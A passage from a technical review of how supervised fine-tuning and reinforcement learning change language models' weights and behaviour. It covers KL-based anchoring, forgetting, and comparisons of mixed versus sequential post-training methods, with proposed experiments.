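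The first RL experiment trained Qwen2-VL to answer questions about images. It used PPO with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The concept axes rotated mainly in the last layer, by a cosine distance of about 0.026, or 13 degrees. The second experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 GSM8K problems, and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. Most of the 18 mathematical concepts barely changed. The clearest exception was "minutes", whose span in the last layer shrank from 0.711 to 0.594.

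That exception may not mean much. The most distant example determines the span, so a shift in one or two of the 50 examples could produce much of the drop. The axis, which averages over all the examples, hardly changed. One would also expect small internal changes from a run that raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

*Capsule Lens* compares RL with the pretraining of CLIP, an image model, from scratch. It includes no SFT run, so it offers no direct evidence that SFT and RL change representations differently. Pretraining restructured concepts throughout CLIP, but SFT on an already trained language model might not. The researchers describe their findings as hypotheses for further study.

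### From weights to behavior

Training that changes a small share of a model's weights can still change a very large number of them. DPO left 95.2% of the weights unchanged in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the remaining 4.8% is about 3.4 billion weights. RL turned DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model into a reasoning model while leaving 86% of its weights unchanged.

The effect of a change also depends on its direction. For a small movement of size d along one direction in the space of weights,

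KL(old policy ‖ new policy) ≈ ½ F d²,

where F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to movement in that direction. If d = 0.01, the divergence is 0.00005 when F = 1 and 0.5 when F = 10,000. Two changes of the same size can therefore affect the outputs very differently.

Zhu and colleagues use this relation in reverse to argue that small changes in the policy imply small changes in the weights. If a training step changes the policy by a divergence of at most K, the weights can move by at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the policy's lowest sensitivity to weight changes in any direction the step uses. The limit is loose if some of those directions barely affect the outputs, because the weights can then move far with little change in behavior.

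Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size, sparsity and rank of weight changes did not consistently correlate with forgetting, whereas KL divergence did.

### Separating the method from the data

Researchers could run a controlled comparison by repeating the chemistry experiment in which Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and two intermediate methods, then measuring the weights and activations of the models trained with each method. The experiment varies the source of the answers separately from whether training includes wrong answers.

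All runs would need the same starting model, prompts, optimizer, range of learning rates and number of updates, with weights kept in FP32 so that rounding could not hide small changes. Researchers would compare checkpoints with similar accuracy and, for the removal test, weight changes of similar size. If imitating the model's own answers changed the network in much the same way as RL did, the data would be a better explanation than the method. Clear remaining differences would suggest that the method matters.

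Training another copy of the model by SFT on the finished RL model's outputs would test whether differences in weights predict differences in behavior. If this copy gave nearly the same answers as the RL model and forgot no more than it did, but its weights had changed in the way typical of SFT, then that pattern of change could not by itself cause forgetting.

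## Whether supervised examples hold a policy in place during RL

People often claim that supervised examples keep a model's outputs from drifting during RL. Most developers train on those examples before RL begins, so the claim is true only if the examples' influence outlasts SFT. That depends on whether anything in the later training still pulls the policy toward the examples or toward the model that SFT produced.

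### Three ways to anchor a policy

A developer can run SFT first and then train on reward alone. Another option is to keep a supervised loss running during RL. A third is to penalize the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. One formula covers everything that can act during RL:

loss = −average reward + λ · average of −log π(y* | x) + β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y* is an example answer to prompt x, π₀ is the reference model, and λ and β set the strength of the two anchors.

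The reward term preserves an existing behavior only if that behavior earns reward. The supervised term preserves the example answers on the example prompts. The KL term preserves the reference model's behavior, good and bad, but developers normally compute it on the RL prompts, so it has no direct effect on kinds of prompts that RL never uses. If λ and β are both zero, the examples determine only the model that RL starts from.

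Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and a flaw in the reward scores the example answer 0.1 lower than the alternative. The table shows how often the model gives the example answer once training has fully minimized the loss on this prompt.

| Arrangement | Example answer at 90% after SFT | Example answer at 10% after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT first, then reward alone | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised loss during RL, λ = 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
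| KL penalty toward the SFT model, β = 0.05 | 55% | 1.5% |

The supervised loss keeps training the model to give the example answer, while the KL penalty preserves that answer only if the SFT model already gave it often. Real training stops well before the minimum, so SFT alone may leave the example answer above 0%. If the reward favored the example answer, all three arrangements would keep it.

### SFT as a starting point

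DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained by RL alone in 2025, mixed languages within a single chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first ran SFT on a few thousand long, readable solutions. Languages still mixed during the RL that followed, so DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. It then ran another round of SFT and RL.

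The supervised examples gave DeepSeek-R1 a more readable style, but the language reward helped maintain that style during RL. The reward also graded the reasoning itself, which removed the freedom that Sullivan and Koller's theorem about unlimited drift assumes.

SFT can still matter a great deal, because it determines which answers RL can reward. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, web-style search, online customer service and instruction following, one after another. They ran SFT before RL on search and customer service, which require tool calls in an exact format that the base model had not learned. They applied RL directly to mathematics and instruction following, because the base model already had the basic skills. When they skipped SFT for search, the share of validly formatted responses fell during RL, and more responses ran into the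 length limit. They describe no matching run that began with SFT, so the result shows that RL failed to learn the format by itself, but not how well RL preserves a format that SFT has taught.

Another measurement, from *ACLArena*, separates the effects of the SFT and RL stages. It checks whether later versions of the model still rank the same next token first in answers the model wrote after its mathematics training. The table shows the results on graduate-level science questions, at the 6.4% of positions where the mathematics-trained model was most uncertain.

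| Latest training stage | Same first choice as the mathematics model |
|---|---|
| SFT for search | 74.1% |
| RL for search | 73.7% |
| SFT for customer service | 69.4% |
| RL for customer service | 69.4% |
| RL for instruction following | 68.4% |

Agreement fell mainly during SFT and barely changed during RL. This is consistent with anchoring, but also with the simpler explanation that RL stays close to wherever it starts, which would preserve the results of SFT whether they were good or bad. The measurement also covers only old questions, so it gives little information about how far RL moved the model on search or customer service. Even when RL changes a model little on average, it can undo a particular behavior, as when it weakened the careful questioning that SFT had taught in Murphy and Saenz's refill task.

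A model that scores well after SFT can still be a poor starting point for RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (ICLR 2026) compared hundreds of models before and after GRPO on mathematics. SFT scores could be high because the training examples were simple or similar to each other. For instance, training only on short examples could raise the score after SFT but lead to a worse model after RL than training on examples of varied length. Loss on held-out solutions and pass@k at large k were better predictors of performance after RL. This makes sense if RL needs occasional successes to reinforce.

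### What each stage does to the other's objective

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* that whichever stage runs second harms the results of the first. They prove one result for each order.

For SFT followed by RL, they assume that SFT has reproduced the distribution of example answers exactly. RL then uses prompts from the same distribution and reaches the exact optimum of its objective, which includes a KL penalty toward the SFT model. Under these conditions, RL raises the SFT loss by

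average over prompts of (ln Z − m/β),

where m is the average reward of the example answers to a prompt and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers. This quantity is never negative.

The result follows almost directly from the first assumption, because if SFT has already reached the lowest possible loss, no later change can lower it. The result does not establish how much the increase matters. Suppose 90% of the example answers are correct, correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β = 0.5. RL raises the success rate to 98.5%, and the SFT loss rises by 0.11 because the model makes fewer of the mistakes in the examples. If every example answer were correct, RL would not change the policy and the loss would not increase.

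For RL followed by SFT, the proof assumes that RL has reached a local maximum of the average reward and that SFT then moves the policy by at least some minimum KL distance. It also assumes that every nearby policy loses reward in proportion to its distance from the maximum. Under these assumptions, SFT must lower the reward.

The last condition matters most, and it fails when different answers earn the same reward. In the toy task with two correct answers, A and B, SFT on examples of B can move a policy far from A without lowering its reward. RL with a KL penalty also doesn't reach the highest possible reward. In the example above, SFT on correct answers alone could raise the success rate from 98.5% toward 100%.

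Niu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to judge whether English sentences were grammatical, using SFT and GRPO in both orders. When GRPO followed SFT, the loss on held-out examples jumped at once and eventually exceeded the original model's. When SFT followed GRPO, reward dropped sharply, and accuracy ended at about 67%, compared with about 69% for the original model.

Loss can rise without accuracy falling. A model that gives its chosen label a probability of 0.999 and labels about 80% of the sentences correctly has an average loss of about 1.4, while a model that gives both labels equal probability has a loss of 0.69. RL tends to make a model more confident, which could account for much of the jump in loss. In the other order, SFT left the model worse than it had been before any training, so that SFT recipe may have been poor whatever came before it.

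*ACLArena* reports a larger test of SFT after RL, with mixed results. The team trained a specialist model for each of the four tasks, then fine-tuned the final sequential model on the specialists' best answers. They compared this with on-policy distillation, in which earlier versions of the model score the current model's own attempts token by token.

| Model | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Natural Questions (search) | Retail customer service | IF-Eval (instructions) |
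|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sequential model | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Then SFT on specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |

SFT recovered the mathematics and search performance that later stages had damaged, but it undid much of what the most recent RL had achieved. Instruction following dropped even though the examples included over 225,000 answers from a specialist that scored 86.2 on the same test, so good examples of a skill were evidently not enough to preserve it. Distillation on the model's own attempts recovered nearly as much and lost far less, which is consistent with the evidence that on-policy data limit forgetting.

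### Keeping a supervised loss during RL

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, combined all three arrangements. OpenAI ran SFT, then RL with a KL penalty toward the SFT model. RL lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, so OpenAI added a next-token loss on pretraining text to the RL objective, which reversed much of the drop. A stronger KL penalty did not fully reverse it and reduced reward more. Because the added loss used pretraining text, it preserved general language ability rather than what the model learned from the SFT examples.

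More recent methods use the supervised loss mainly to teach the model things it would not discover by itself. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, introduce CHORD, which minimizes

(1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · SFT loss.

SFT followed by RL is the special case where μ starts at 1 and then switches to 0. CHORD-μ instead lowers μ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps and then holds it there. CHORD-φ keeps μ fixed at 0.1 but multiplies each example token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so the model learns mostly from tokens with intermediate probabilities. The GRPO loss has no KL penalty.

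The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics and general knowledge, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on tool use. DeepSeek-R1 generated the example answers. "Best SFT" is the SFT checkpoint with the highest test score.

| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.8 | 11.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
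| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD-μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD-φ | 62.5 | 18.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

In tool use, supervised examples added little to RL alone, however the two were combined. In mathematics the examples helped, but not when the supervised loss had a constant weight μ and no token weights. With μ at 0.1 or 0.5, the model did worse than with the decaying schedule and could do worse than with RL alone. With μ at 0.02, it did not do much better than with RL alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the supervised and RL losses pull the model toward different ways of reasoning.

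The answer lengths support this. The original model averaged 659 tokens per mathematics answer, and DeepSeek-R1's examples averaged 6,132. The trained model's answers averaged 1,423 tokens after RL alone, 2,444 after CHORD-φ, and 6,081 after CHORD-μ. A supervised loss pulls a policy toward its examples, so if another model wrote them, it can increase drift from the base model rather than limit it.

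CHORD-φ limits this pull, but it also weakens the supervised loss on the unlikely tokens that a rare case may depend on, as dynamic fine-tuning does. A token with a probability of 0.001 gets 1/250 of the weight of one at 0.5.

### Whether mixing beats SFT followed by RL

Several of the papers that report gains from mixed training used SFT baselines that were too weak. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced the weakness to two bugs in widely used training software.

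The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed. To save memory, developers often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients before updating the model. When the optimizer ran on the CPU, DeepSpeed gave it only the first part's gradient and silently dropped the rest. The other bug, in OpenRLHF, averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the results without weighting them by length. If one part has 100 tokens with a loss of 1 and another has 900 tokens with a loss of 2, the correct average is 1.9, but this method gives 1.5. Fixing both bugs raised an SFT model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.3 to 54.0. A model trained with a separate program that didn't have the DeepSpeed bug scored 53.8.

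The next table compares corrected SFT and RL with three mixed methods, using the scores their developers published. SRFT adds a supervised loss to the RL loss in every batch. HPT switches to SFT on a problem when every rollout fails. Prefix-RFT has the model continue from the opening of an expert solution. All scores are averages over several benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
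|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |

Limozin and colleagues themselves also ran two other mixed methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT. On the mathematics benchmarks with Qwen, LUFFY scored 46.3 and ReLIFT scored 48.8, both below SFT alone. Shortening the RL stage after SFT from 500 steps to 50 lowered the mathematics average only from 57.0 to 55.6, and the whole pipeline then needed less computation than either LUFFY or ReLIFT.

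The Llama results help explain why running SFT before RL works. Llama had less mathematical pretraining than Qwen2.5-Math, so it rarely solves these problems at first. After SFT, RL began with a training reward of about 60%, whereas LUFFY and ReLIFT began near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. SFT helped by making success common enough for RL to reinforce. This benefit comes from the starting point and doesn't require supervised examples to hold the policy in place during RL.

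SRFT's lead in other subjects is some evidence for keeping the supervised loss during RL. Most of that lead comes from one test, GPQA, on which SRFT scored 46.4 and SFT followed by RL scored 40.6. SFT alone scored 24.6, about the score expected from guessing on four-option questions, so RL seems to have corrected a weakness that SFT left.

These comparisons are not conclusive evidence against mixing, because they cover only training on mathematics and the published Llama scores for the mixed methods come from runs with a simpler prompt. Limozin and colleagues also did not test whether mixed training improves a model that has already had a proper SFT stage, which it might. They did not test CHORD either, though they list it among the methods whose SFT baselines may need checking. CHORD starts from instruction-tuned models and uses far fewer examples, so its results may not follow the same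 pattern. The same doubt about baselines applies to MIFO, which uses the same training data as the methods in the table.

Benchmark scores also can't show whether RL preserved what the model learned from SFT. In the Qwen runs, accuracy rose during RL even as the average answer fell from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700, which partly undid the long-winded style the model had learned from SFT.

### Anchoring SFT itself

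SFT can move a model far from its base, so developers who want SFT to limit drift during RL may first have to limit the drift that SFT itself causes. The obvious method is to add a KL penalty toward the base model to the SFT loss. Palmyra x6's developer describes a KL term in SFT in its own report on the model (August 2026). But with a fixed penalty, fitting the examples and staying close to the base model remain in conflict throughout training, so the model ends at a compromise between the two.

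Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, propose a moving target instead. Their method, Anchored Learning, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the base model in the ordinary way, and freeze the result.
2. Return to the base model. For each next token, blend the current model's probabilities with the frozen SFT model's.
3. Train the current model to match the blend for several passes through the data.
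4. Build a new blend from the updated model and repeat.

With a direct average of the probabilities and a blending weight of α, they prove that

KL(blend ‖ current model) ≤ α · KL(SFT model ‖ current model).

Each target is therefore only a limited distance from the current model, but the bound does not limit the total distance over many rounds. Suppose the base model gives a new answer 10% of the time and the SFT model gives it 98% of the time. With α = 0.5 and perfect matching, the rate rises to 54%, 76%, 87%, 92.5% and 95.3% over five rounds. Wang, Sun and colleagues prove that, with perfect matching, the process converges to the ordinary SFT model. If it forgets less than ordinary SFT in practice, this must be because training stops early, the matching is imperfect, or the gradual path leads to better weights.

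It does forget less in the experiments, which by default average the two models' scores before the softmax rather than their probabilities. The table shows accuracy after training Qwen2.5 models on iGSM, a set of synthetic school-level mathematics problems. The baseline is SFT at a tenth of the usual learning rate.

| Model size | Method | iGSM | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Base model | 18.4 | 57.1 |
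| 3 billion | SFT, low learning rate | 93.0 | 49.6 |
| 3 billion | Anchored Learning | 93.6 | 53.3 |
| 7 billion | Base model | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| 7 billion | SFT, low learning rate | 97.0 | 59.2 |
| 7 billion | Anchored Learning | 96.8 | 61.6 |

Anchored Learning halved the loss of general ability in the smaller model and reduced it by more than a quarter in the larger one, at nearly the same accuracy on the new task. It takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary SFT. Wang, Sun and colleagues also report a better trade-off than SFT with a fixed KL penalty, but they tested that penalty only at a strength of 0.2, so a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap. Their experiments end with SFT, so it remains to be tested whether a model that has drifted less during SFT also drifts less during RL, or keeps more rare answers.

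### Testing anchors on rare prompts

The anchoring experiments described here measured averages over common tasks. To test the common claim, researchers would need to track a model's responses to a rare kind of prompt, such as a medical emergency, from SFT through RL.

All runs should start RL from the same SFT model, which must already handle emergencies reasonably well so that there is behavior to preserve. One run would train on reward alone, one would add a KL penalty, and one would add the supervised loss. The supervised run needs a control with the same number of examples but no emergencies. If both versions preserved the model's handling of emergencies equally well, the examples would be limiting changes to the policy in general. If only the version with emergencies did, they would be preserving the particular answers they contain.

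The researchers should also vary whether the RL prompts include emergencies. If they do, RL can directly reinforce or damage the model's response to emergencies, and the KL penalty constrains changes to that response. If they do not, any damage must come from training on other prompts, and an ordinary KL penalty does not directly constrain the emergency response. In that case, a developer could compute the penalty on a separate set of emergency prompts, which would not need expert answers.

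The strength of each anchor matters as much as its type. In the toy example with a flawed reward, a supervised weight of 0.05 left the example answer at 50% when the prompt was equally common in both datasets. If emergencies made up 10% of the examples but 1% of the RL prompts, the supervised loss would count ten times as much on them relative to the reward, enough to bring the example answer to 100%. Each arrangement should therefore be tested at several strengths, and the fair comparison is success on emergencies at the same level of reward on ordinary prompts.

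Drift also needs to be measured separately on the emergencies. If they made up 1% of prompts, a KL divergence of 3 on them and 0.02 elsewhere would average only about 0.05.
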